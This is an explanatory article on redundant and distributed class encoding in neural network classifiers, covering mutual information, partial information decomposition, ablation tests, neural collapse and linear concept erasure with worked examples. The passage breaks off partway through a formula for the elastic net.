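# Do low-ranked neural features carry class information? Redundant and distributed encoding in neural networks

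## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. The network computes a long series of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer. Researchers who want to explain an answer often rank these numbers by how much each one contributed to it, then study the top of the ranking. Hundreds of lower-ranked numbers each contributed almost nothing. They may have no bearing on the class, or they may carry good evidence about it that the network weighs lightly or does not use. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from the ranking alone, but disabling the top-ranked numbers can help. If the low-ranked numbers also carry class information, the network may still classify the image correctly.

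### One classifier and its last layer

A classifier applies its layers in order. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) study networks made only of such neurons. Convolutional layers, which are common in image models, slide a small set of weights across the whole picture for each channel, producing a map with one value for each position. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) averages each map to one number, so that a channel has a single value, as an ordinary neuron does. A *unit* is one neuron or one channel, and its activation is the number or map it produces for a given picture.

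The last step is simpler than the rest. Write h_j for the activation of unit j in the final hidden layer. For each class c the network computes the score

s_c = Σ_j (w_cj × h_j) + b_c

where w_cj is the weight from unit j to class c and b_c is the bias of that class. The class with the highest score is the answer. Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can read off what each unit put into it: the *contribution* of unit j to class c is the product w_cj × h_j. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives unit 17 an activation of 2.0 and unit 40 an activation of 4.0, and their weights to "cat" are 1.5 and 0.1. Unit 17 contributes 3.0 and unit 40 only 0.4, although unit 40 responds twice as strongly.

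Sorting the units by contribution gives a ranking for one picture and one class, and averaging over many pictures of cats gives a ranking for "cat" in general. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) instead sorts units by the absolute size of the weight, ignoring the activation. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) subtracts each unit's average score over all classes from its score for each class, because a unit that adds 3.0 to every class doesn't favor any of them. A unit can rank high by one measure and low by another, so "low-ranked" always means low by some stated measure.

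Researchers can rank and disable directions and latents as well as units. A *direction* is a weighted combination of many units and, like a unit, has one value for each picture. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active components, called *latents*, chosen from a large dictionary. A *feature* is anything in a layer that researchers can rank and disable, whether a unit, a direction or a latent.

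### Carrying, using and needing

Three questions about a low-ranked unit are easy to confuse. Does it carry *class information*, meaning that its activation reduces uncertainty about the correct class? Does the network use it, so that changing its activation changes the class scores? Does the network need it, so that disabling it lowers accuracy? Researchers usually measure class information by mutual information, which gives the reduction in uncertainty in bits, or by the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the class from the unit's activation.

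A toy network with two classes and four units shows how much the answers can differ. Units A, B and C all output 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, while unit D outputs 1 for every picture. The score for "cat" is 2.0 × A + 1.5 × C + 0.5, and the score for "dog" is 1.0 × D. Unit B's outgoing weights are both zero. A cat gets 4.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", and a dog gets 0.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", so the network makes no mistakes.

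B is a perfect copy of A, the top unit, so a classifier given only B would never err, yet the network neither uses nor needs B. The network uses A, which makes the largest contribution, but does not need it. With A set to zero, a cat still scores 2.0 for cat against 1.0 for dog, because C is enough. If someone disables both A and C, the network labels every cat a dog, even though B still separates the two classes perfectly. D never varies, so it carries no information about the class, but setting it to zero makes the network label every dog a cat.

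Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove the general point behind unit B with a construction of the same size. A layer holds two independent quantities, M and Z, and the classifier's answer depends only on the sign of Z. A reader can recover M from the layer without error, but changing M never changes the answer. Su and Zhang also distinguish two senses in which a layer can carry a quantity. The layer encodes the quantity if it shares any information with it, and the quantity is decodable if some reader of a stated kind, such as a linear one, can recover it within a stated error. For example, a layer that holds only the square of a number determines the number's size, but no reader can recover its sign. A reader may therefore fail because the signal is missing, the reader is too weak, or the sample is too small to show an effect.

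*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a warning that applies to unit D. Damage after removal shows that a component is necessary, but not what information it carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between causality and decodability, in both directions, in trained image models that count objects.

### Redundant, distributed, or both

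An encoding is *redundant* when several features carry the same class information, so that any of them can replace the others. Units A, B and C are the simplest case. Amjad and colleagues point out that ranking neurons by class information makes two identical neurons both look important, although the layer could do without either one if the outgoing weights were adjusted.

An encoding is *distributed* when class information is spread over many features. The information in different features may overlap or differ, and some of it may be available only from several features jointly and from none of them alone, which is called *synergy*. The standard example, which Amjad and colleagues also use, is exclusive-or. Suppose two on-off units are each on for half of the cats and half of the dogs, and a picture shows a cat exactly when one unit is on and the other is off. Either unit alone predicts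 the class no better than chance, but together they determine it. A final linear layer cannot use this information, even though the two units contain it, because no weighted sum of their activations is high for all the cats and low for all the dogs.

An encoding can be both distributed and redundant, even though "distributed" suggests that every part matters and "redundant" suggests that some parts are spare. Imagine a hundred units that each vote for the correct one of two classes on 60% of pictures, with independent errors. A majority vote over all of them is right about 98% of the time, and a vote over any fifty about 92%. The encoding is distributed because no unit is much use alone, and it is redundant because half the units do nearly as well as all of them, although none is a copy of another.

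*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) makes the point precise by counting, for any piece of information, how many sources can each supply it alone and how many are indispensable. The counts are three and zero for three exact copies, and zero and three for a three-way exclusive-or. If any two of three sources supply the information but no single source does, both counts are zero, so the information is spread out and also robust to the loss of any one source. One such code, for three classes numbered 0, 1 and 2, uses a number R drawn at random from the same three values for each picture. The three units output R, R + Y and R + 2Y, where Y is the class and addition is modulo 3. Each output alone is random whatever the class, but any two determine Y exactly.

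Neuroscience has an older contrast that resembles this one. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that Jerry Lettvin introduced the name in a course at MIT around 1969, and that Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a very similar idea two years earlier, calling the cells gnostic neurons. Barwich (2019) objects in *The Value of Failure in Science* that the two ideas differ, and that nobody settled whether the cell was for one particular grandmother or for grandmothers in general. At the other extreme is ensemble coding, in which one neuron responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies the person. Sparse coding lies between the two, with a small group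 of cells responding to each concept. A grandmother-cell code may also be redundant. Gross notes that many cells could share the same response, so losing one or two might have no effect. In Lettvin's story, a surgeon has to destroy several thousand "mother cells" before his patient loses the idea of his mother.

### Two tests and two readouts

*Ablation* means disabling a feature and measuring the network again. The experimenter sets the feature to zero, to its mean over many pictures, or to the value it takes on another input. A ranking of features allows two tests. The *keep-only test* disables everything except the k top-ranked features, and shows how many features are enough to identify the class. The *removal test* disables only the k top-ranked features, and shows how many must be disabled before the network can no longer identify the class.

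Either test requires something that reads the class from the features that remain. A *fixed readout* is the network's own later layers, unchanged after training, and it tests what the network can still do with those features. A *refitted readout* is a new classifier that the experimenter trains on the remaining features. It tests what class information they still contain, within the limits of the classifier and its training data. For example, *Neural network fast-classifies biological images using features selected after their random-forests-importance* (2020) removes the 100 most discriminating features and trains a new classifier on the others.

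A layer of ten units serves as an example for the tests. Units 1 to 9 output 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and their weights to the "cat" score fall in equal steps from 1.40 to 1.00. Unit 10 responds to indoor scenes, which are equally common in the cat and dog pictures, and its weight is zero. The "dog" score is always 1.50. Half of the test pictures show cats, so a network that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. In this example, ablating a unit means setting its output to zero.

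| Test | Units left | Score for "cat" on a cat | Accuracy, fixed readout | Accuracy, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None disabled | 1–10 | 10.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the top 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 50% | 100% |
| Keep only the top 2 | 1, 2 | 2.75 | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the top 7 | 8, 9, 10 | 2.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the top 8 | 9, 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the top 9 | 10 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |

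With the fixed readout, two units are enough to identify the class, but eight must be removed before classification fails. If units 1 and 2 had held all the evidence, removing them would have been enough. This shows that the network can still classify from units ranked well below those two. Amjad and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained layer, where 100 neurons were enough to classify but about 250 had to be removed before classification failed.

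Strictly, the gap supports a conclusion only about groups of units. Units 1 and 2 determine the class, and so do units 8 and 9, so either pair can replace the other. The low-ranked units need not be copies of the top ones. Unit 3 might respond to whiskers and unit 7 to pointed ears, and the table would be the same if every cat in the test set has both. When accuracy is below 100%, even the conclusion about groups is weaker, because two groups that each reach 90% may fail on different pictures.

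The number of units needed to identify the class and the number that must be removed to prevent this also depend on the readout. A single unit doesn't reach the fixed readout's threshold of 1.50, but a refitted classifier can lower that threshold. With refitting, one unit is therefore enough, and nine must be removed. Unit 9 carried class information before refitting too, but the fixed readout could not identify the class from that unit alone.

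The replacement value matters too. Suppose ablation sets each unit to its mean, 0.5, instead of to zero. Each disabled unit then adds half its weight to "cat" on every picture, including those of dogs. The network now needs seven units to pass the keep-only test, and in the removal test, removing just three makes it label the dogs as cats. The remaining units carry the same information as before, but the constant push towards "cat" makes the fixed readout fail. Refitting the readout gives the same result under zero and mean ablation, because a unit that never varies carries no information, whatever its value.

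### What a list of top features leaves out

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and it often produces a short list of units or SAE latents that account for an answer such as "cat". Such a list can correctly explain the decision, since the listed features are enough to produce it if the keep-only test succeeds. For the layer in the table, the list would contain units 1 and 2 but omit seven units that each determine the class completely.

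The omission does no harm until somebody acts on the list. If an engineer disables units 1 and 2 to stop the network from recognising cats, the network will still recognise them as well as before. If the engineer disables eight units, the network does fail, but a new classifier trained on the other two still finds every cat. The opposite error is to dismiss a unit because the network does well without it. That unit may carry all the class information, and other units may be able to replace it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, name redundancy across units as one reason it is hard to extrapolate from single neurons to whole networks.

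In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to distinguish between the information they can decode from a layer and the information that later computation uses, and to test the link by changing the information and observing the effect. They also note that in a deep network, unlike in a single-layer example, later components can partly compensate for an ablation, so the measured effect reflects both the disabled part and the response of everything after it.

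## Theory: what one feature and many features can tell about a class

### Scoring one feature

Before anyone looks at a picture its class is uncertain, and *entropy* measures how uncertain. If class y has probability p(y), the entropy of the class Y is

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

in bits. Two equally likely classes give 1 bit and ten give about 3.32. Reading the activation T of a feature makes some classes likelier and others less so. The entropy of the revised probabilities, averaged over the values of T, is the conditional entropy H(Y|T). The *mutual information* between the feature and the class is the drop from one to the other:

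I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

The mutual information between a feature T and the class Y is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it equals H(Y) when the feature determines the class. It also equals H(T) − H(T|Y), so a feature that hardly varies cannot have high mutual information with the class. But a feature may vary a great deal, for example with the lighting, and have no class information.

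Useful features can have very low scores. Each of the hundred voters in the previous section has only 0.029 bits of information about the class, although their majority vote is nearly always right. A unit that detects one of ten classes perfectly has only 0.47 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class. For such units, Amjad and colleagues use a second score, which is the largest divergence between the distribution of a neuron's outputs on any one class and its distribution over all classes. The perfect detector gets 3.32 bits, the maximum. But if one class is easy and every neuron separates that class best, the ranking doesn't reflect how well the neurons separate the other nine.

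Amjad and colleagues estimate mutual information in trained networks by rounding each activation to one of two values and counting how often each value occurs with each class. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, individual neurons in the second hidden layer had higher mutual information with the class than those in the first. A whole layer cannot contain more class information than the layer it is computed from, so Amjad and colleagues read the higher individual values as a sign of growing redundancy. Arithmetic supports this reading. Ten classes allow at most 3.32 bits of class information, and if 100 neurons average more than 0.033 bits each, their sum exceeds that limit and must count some information more than once.

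### Duplicates and exclusive-or

What two features tell jointly follows from a different sum:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁)

The last term is the information T₂ adds about the class once T₁ is known. With two equally likely classes, two perfect copies of the class each carry 1 bit, and the last term is zero. In the exclusive-or pair from the previous section, each unit alone carries zero bits, and the last term is 1 bit. Ranking units by their individual mutual information with the class puts both copies at the top and both exclusive-or units at the bottom. Pruning the lowest-ranked units therefore loses the class information in the exclusive-or case.

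A more careful ranking starts with the best feature, then at each step picks the one that adds the most class information to those already chosen. This skips the duplicate, but it does not help with the exclusive-or pair, because at the first step each member scores the same as a dead unit.

### Splitting information into parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to describe all such cases at once, *partial information decomposition* (PID). For two features it has a redundant part R, which either feature supplies, a unique part for each feature, U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part S, which only the pair supplies:

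I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

That makes three measurable quantities and four unknowns. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives only the difference R − S. An older measure, interaction information, is this difference with the sign reversed. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) explains that a negative value means redundancy exceeds synergy, although both can be present. Two features therefore score zero whenever their redundancy and synergy are equal, even if both are large.

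To separate R from S, we have to define one of the four parts independently. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller of the two features' information about each class, averaged over the classes. Bertschinger and colleagues later defined unique information instead. Their U₁ is the smallest value of I(T₁;Y|T₂) over all joint distributions that preserve how each feature relates to the class, however the two features relate to each other. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) adopts this definition.

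The table applies both definitions to four small cases, with all classes equally likely. The last two columns list the redundant part, the unique part of each unit, and the synergistic part.

| Case | Each unit alone | Both units | Minimum redundancy (Williams and Beer's choice) | Unique information (Bertschinger's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, duplicate units | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
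| Two classes, exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat, dog or truck; one unit fires only for trucks, the other only for dogs | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.67, 0 |
| Four classes, one for each setting of two independent on-off units | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The definitions agree only on the extreme cases. In the last row, each unit narrows the four classes to two, but the units split the classes differently. Williams and Beer's measure counts one bit as redundant because both units provide the same amount of information, even though the units are independent and neither could replace the other. Bertschinger's measure assigns each unit one bit of unique information, which seems the better description.

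A better definition will not settle everything either. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more features, no measure can meet all three of these modest demands: no part is negative, independent features that together make up the target have no redundancy, and relabelling the values does not change the result. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) describes a system of three sources whose parts cannot add up to the total under the usual axioms. Whether independent units can be redundant is also disputed. A review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), proves that some plausible sets of demands force the redundancy of any two independent units to zero. Yet if a picture belongs to the class only when both units are on, seeing that either one is off rules out the class, and it is natural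 to call that shared information.

The number of parts is a more practical obstacle. Two features give four parts, three give 18 and four give 166. The number of synergistic parts grows faster than exponentially, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). Nobody can carry out the full decomposition for a layer of 512 units, so researchers have used small or aggregated versions on neural networks. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), as cited by Amjad and colleagues, studied a network with one hidden layer and found one phase of training with much redundant information and another with much unique information. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) decomposes a single neuron's output into what its recurrent input and its target input explain. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs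 Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies two-source decompositions to large language models. None of these studies fully describes the information each unit in a layer carries about a class.

Even so, the mixed parts that appear with three features show what such an inventory might contain. In Williams and Beer's scheme, one of these parts is the information available either from unit 1 alone or from units 2 and 3 jointly. Suppose unit 1 copies the class, and the exclusive-or of units 2 and 3 also gives the class. Unit 1 then ranks at the top with a perfect score and units 2 and 3 rank at the bottom with scores of zero, but together they can replace unit 1 completely if the decoder is non-linear.

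### Many weak features with shared errors

Perfect copies and exclusive-or pairs are rare among real units. More often, each unit predicts the class only slightly better than chance, and how well the units predict it together depends heavily on whether they make their mistakes on the same pictures.

Let n units have the same small preference for cats over dogs. The mean activation of each is higher by δ for cats, and around its class mean each varies from picture to picture with variance σ². Neuroscientists call this variation noise, though in an ordinary classifier nothing about it need be random, since it comes from differences in pose, colour and background. Let ρ be the correlation of this noise between any two units. The sum of the n activations then has class means that differ by nδ. Its variance is nσ² from the units themselves plus n(n−1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing the squared difference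 of the means by the variance gives the squared discriminability:

d′² = nδ² / (σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ))

If the noise is normal, the classes are equally likely, and the threshold is midway between the two means, a classifier that uses the sum is correct with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No other classifier does better, because the units are interchangeable. The next table uses δ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

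| Units kept | Accuracy, ρ = 0 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 79% | 72% |
| 20 | 87% | 74% |
| 50 | 96% | 77% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 79% |

A single unit is equally informative in both columns, so no single-feature score can distinguish them. But cutting 100 units to 20 loses about 12 points when the errors are independent and only about 4 when they are slightly shared (ρ = 0.1). In the second case, the errors of the 80 removed units mostly repeat those of the remaining 20, and even an unlimited number of such units would be only as informative as ten independent ones.

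Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, derive the same formula for on-off neurons and put the turning point at about 1/ρ units. They regard ρ = 0.1 as typical of neurons in the retina and cortex. In their example, squared discriminability is 9 with 100 neurons and 10 with 1,000, whereas independent neurons would give 100 and 1,000.

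In practice, this comparison can mislead because accuracy has a ceiling. Going from 200 independent units to 100 halves d′² but lowers accuracy only from 99.98% to 99.4%, so an experimenter who looks at accuracy alone might call the removed units redundant. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* avoids this problem by measuring linear Fisher information, which is related to d′², adds up across uncorrelated populations, and does not level off as accuracy does.

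Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose each unit's mean activation is 1.0 for dogs and 1.5 for cats. The threshold for the sum of 100 units is 125, but 20 units sum to only about 20 for a dog and 30 for a cat. If the experimenter sets the other 80 units to zero and keeps the threshold at 125, the network classifies practically everything as a dog and its accuracy falls to 50%. Setting those units to their mean, 1.25, keeps the threshold centred and gives the figures in the table.

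*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (2013) shows that positive correlation can greatly improve a population code when the neurons differ from one another, so shared noise does not always mean redundancy. In a two-unit example, unit 1 has the preference δ = 0.5 and gives 60% accuracy alone. Unit 2 has no preference and no class information, but its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with that of unit 1. A linear classifier that subtracts 0.9 times unit 2 from unit 1 cancels much of the noise and reaches 72% accuracy. Any ranking by mutual information puts unit 2 last, but removing it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. A linear final layer can use this kind of synergy, which makes it more likely to matter in a real classifier than exclusive-or.

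### Neural collapse and the last layer

The calculation assumed that every unit has some preference between the classes. There is a possible reason for this in the last hidden layer of a well-trained classifier. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept training them well after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The researchers tracked the last hidden layer's activations throughout.

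In what Papyan and colleagues call *neural collapse*, the activations for pictures of the same class moved ever closer to their class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible. For C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C−1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart. The classifier's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the classifier came to assign each picture to the class with the nearest mean. Because the centred means add up to zero, C of them fill only C−1 dimensions. In a layer of 512 units with ten classes, all the remaining variation lies in nine dimensions.

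Collapse does not require all 512 units to have class information. In one possible layer, unit 1 fires only for the first class, unit 2 only for the second, and so on up to unit 10, while the other 502 units stay silent. The class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so the layer is perfectly collapsed, but the 502 silent units have no class information. Rotating this arrangement at random in the 512-dimensional space preserves every length and angle, but each unit now almost certainly has a different value for each of the ten classes, so each unit alone determines the class. The lengths and angles of the class means therefore don't determine how many units have class information.

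A random subset of units can keep all the classes apart in the rotated layout but not in the other. In the rotated layout, 50 units chosen at random keep about 10% of every squared distance between class means, give or take 2 percentage points, so the ten classes stay well apart. In the other layout, 50 random units include on average one of the ten units that separate the classes. Later experiments also refit classifiers on random subsets of units. If some variation within classes remains, the previous calculation applies, and d′² shrinks in proportion to the number of units when the noise is independent and by less when it is shared.

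Collapse also depends on certain conditions. Papyan and colleagues measured it on training pictures, in the last hidden layer, with equal numbers of pictures in each class. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) also lists balanced classes as a requirement and adds that the layer needs at least C−1 dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) includes noise-free labels and training past zero error among the requirements. Next-word prediction doesn't meet the noise-free label requirement, because the same opening words can continue in different ways. These results don't predict full collapse in early layers or on new pictures, where one should expect partial collapse at most.

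### Redundancy from the spectrum of activations

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer as a message and measures how much of its capacity the network uses, without reference to the classes. The method computes the covariance matrix of the activations and sorts its eigenvalues, which give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, the activations vary mostly along a few directions and the many units largely repeat one another. If they fall slowly, the network uses most of the available space. The paper summarises the fall by an exponent α, with the k-th eigenvalue roughly proportional to k^α, so a more negative α suggests a more redundant code.

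Marshall and Kirchner expected some redundancy because it allows error correction. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction D of the units at each layer. A dense code with no spare capacity keeps only (1−D)^N of its capacity after N such layers, whereas a code that can restore the losses keeps about 1−D. With D = 0.2 and five layers, the dense code keeps 33% and the error-correcting code about 80%. In an image network trained without dropout, they found exponents just below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and at or below −1 at the end, which indicates more redundancy at both ends than in the middle. In a large language model, the exponent stayed above −1 throughout. The power law fitted the last layers of the image network poorly, so the exponents there are approximate.

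The spectrum is a limited guide to class information. It could fall steeply because of differences in brightness that are unrelated to the class, while the class information lies in a direction of small variance. The spectrum also misses nonlinear dependence. If T is symmetric around zero, T and T² have zero correlation even though T determines T². Rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the two collapsed layers of the last section have the same spectrum, although one has ten useful units and the other has 512. Covariance can show that a layer uses few directions, but not how many units carry class information.

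### Deleting a class by deleting directions

Deleting a direction differs from disabling a unit because a direction may involve hundreds of units. To delete a direction u from an activation vector x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along u and keeps everything perpendicular to u. Deleting the direction v that a trained linear classifier uses does not always remove the class information. For the pair of units with shared noise, the best classifier uses v = (1, −0.9) and is right 72% of the time. Deleting v leaves only the direction (0.9, 1). The classes still differ along this direction because unit 1 contributes to it, and a new classifier is right 55% of the time.

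In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded by repeating the deletion. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. They used it to remove gender information from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that this information spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

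INLP's need for many rounds is largely a property of the method, so it is not strong evidence that the vectors are redundant. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, sets its direction mainly by the examples nearest the boundary, so deleting that direction may leave most of the two classes apart. When they instead delete the direction between the class means, one deletion does what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

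*LEACE* (2023) proves a general theorem that if all classes have the same mean activation vector, no linear predictor can do better than a constant on any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that networks usually minimise. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation vector with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every example, so its original loss was no lower than a constant's. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant on cross-entropy, the class means are equal.

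For two classes it is therefore enough to delete m = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of the means. Least-squares regression predicts the class by projecting the activations onto a weight vector v, and Σv points along m, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the two-unit example Σv points along (1, 0), so deleting it disables unit 1 and leaves only a unit with no class information. For other classifiers, such as support vector machines, Σv may point in a slightly different direction from m. With C classes, the differences between the means span at most C−1 directions, and deleting those is enough.

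*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, also asks which deletion disturbs the activations least. With μ the overall mean, its answer for two classes is

x′ = x − m × (v·(x − μ)) / (v·m)

In the example, with activations measured from their means, this replaces unit 1 with 0.9 times unit 2, which is the best linear estimate of unit 1's noise. Plain deletion would set unit 1 to zero. When there are many classes, *LEACE* deletes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of the language model BERT, *LEACE* deletes 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

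A class can be highly redundant across units and still occupy one direction, so the number of INLP rounds is not the number of copies. Suppose a hundred units are all exact copies of the class label. Removing the class by disabling units means disabling all hundred. But the difference of the class means points along the single direction (1, 1, …, 1), and deleting that direction removes every copy at once.

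### What linear deletion leaves behind

When two classes have equal mean activations, no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction under a convex loss. It can still be more accurate, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose activations for cats are 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and −0.9 in the tenth, and for dogs the signs are reversed. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the activation no weight. But classifying positive activations as cats and negative ones as dogs is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks members of one class above members of the other. A linear score may still rank the classes well when their means are equal.

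Non-linear readers can recover class information that linear readers cannot. For exclusive-or, the class means are equal from the start, so linear erasure deletes nothing and the pair still determines the class. Classes may also differ only in spread. If two normal distributions have the same mean and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, a reader that uses only the distance from the mean is right 66% of the time. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 81.6% after their own method. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear reader without ruining the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data are generated, because a layer could in principle hold the class in encrypted form.

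Erasure leaves no class information in two cases involving normal distributions. In the first, each class has a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance matrix, so the distributions differ only in their means. Erasure makes the means equal, so the distributions become identical and no reader can separate them. In the second, the activations as a whole are normal and the class depends on them only through one weighted sum v·x. What remains after deleting Σv is uncorrelated with v·x. Because these quantities are jointly normal, it is also independent of v·x, and therefore of the class.

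A collapsed layer meets neither condition, and how many directions must be deleted depends on whether the task is to detect one class or to tell all the classes apart. Deleting all C−1 directions makes every activation identical, which removes all class information. With ten classes, deleting only the direction that separates the cat mean from the mean of everything else moves the cats to the exact centre of the other nine classes. No linear yes-or-no predictor for "cat" then beats a constant under a convex loss. But a refitted ten-way linear classifier, which picks the highest of ten scores, still classifies every picture correctly, including the cats, because the ten class means remain distinct.

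## Ranking features by their contribution to the decision

Researchers rank a layer's features by several quantities, each specific to one image, one class or the whole network.

### How researchers make a ranking

The simplest rankings use only the trained weights. Sorting units by the size of w_cj, the weight from unit j to class c, gives a ranking for each class. Sorting them by the combined size of all their outgoing weights gives a single ranking for the network. Both rankings ignore how strongly each unit activates.

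A unit's contribution, defined earlier as weight times activation, takes into account how strongly the unit fires. When researchers rank units for a class by their average contribution, the ranking depends on which pictures they average over. Suppose that one picture in a thousand shows a cat, and that a unit with a weight of 2.0 to "cat" outputs 3.0 on cat pictures and 0 on all others. Its average contribution is 6.0 over the cat pictures but only 0.006 over all pictures. A unit that outputs 0.5 on every picture, with a weight of 0.1, averages 0.05 either way, so it ranks above the first unit when the average covers all pictures.

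A third method disables one feature at a time and records how much accuracy falls, for one class or for all of them. The result depends on which other features remain. In the four-unit network described earlier, disabling A, B or C alone doesn't reduce accuracy, while disabling D reduces it by 50 percentage points. The method therefore ranks D, which carries no class information, above the three perfect detectors, which tie for last.

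Units in earlier layers have no direct weight to a class, so researchers replace the weight with the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's activation. In the last layer, activation times gradient equals activation times weight. In earlier layers, this product can mislead, because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes from the current activations. For example, if a unit has activation h = 2 and the class score is min(h, 1), the gradient is zero. The unit seems to contribute nothing, although the score would fall from 1 to 0 without it.

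*Integrated Gradients* corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline h′, often all zeros, to the actual activations h:

contribution of unit j = (h_j − h′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂h_j (h′ + t(h − h′)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole score. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the score and its value at the baseline, so redundant units split the credit, and each gets less as their number grows. If ten units each output 1 and the score is min(h₁ + … + h₁₀, 1), any one of them can produce the full score. Integrated Gradients then gives each unit 0.1, while activation times gradient and accuracy lost both give each unit zero.

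| Ranking by | Applies to | A low rank means that |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | one class, or the network | the final layer gives the feature little weight |
| Weight × activation | one picture and class; one class if averaged | the feature adds little to the score |
| Accuracy lost | one class, or the network | the other features manage without it |
| Activation × gradient | one picture and class | a small change in the feature hardly moves the score |
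| Integrated Gradients | one picture and class | the feature accounts for little of the score's rise from the baseline |

### Twenty features instead of 2,048

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. When it classifies images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each class score is a sum over all 2,048 units. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features unchanged and replaced the final layer, which they call dense, with a sparse one in which most weights are exactly zero.

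They fitted the new layer with an *elastic net*, which adds two penalties to an ordinary linear model. In its simplest form, for a numerical target y, it minimises

(1/2N) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j x_ij)² + λ Σ_j [(1 − α) β_j²/2 + α|β_j|]

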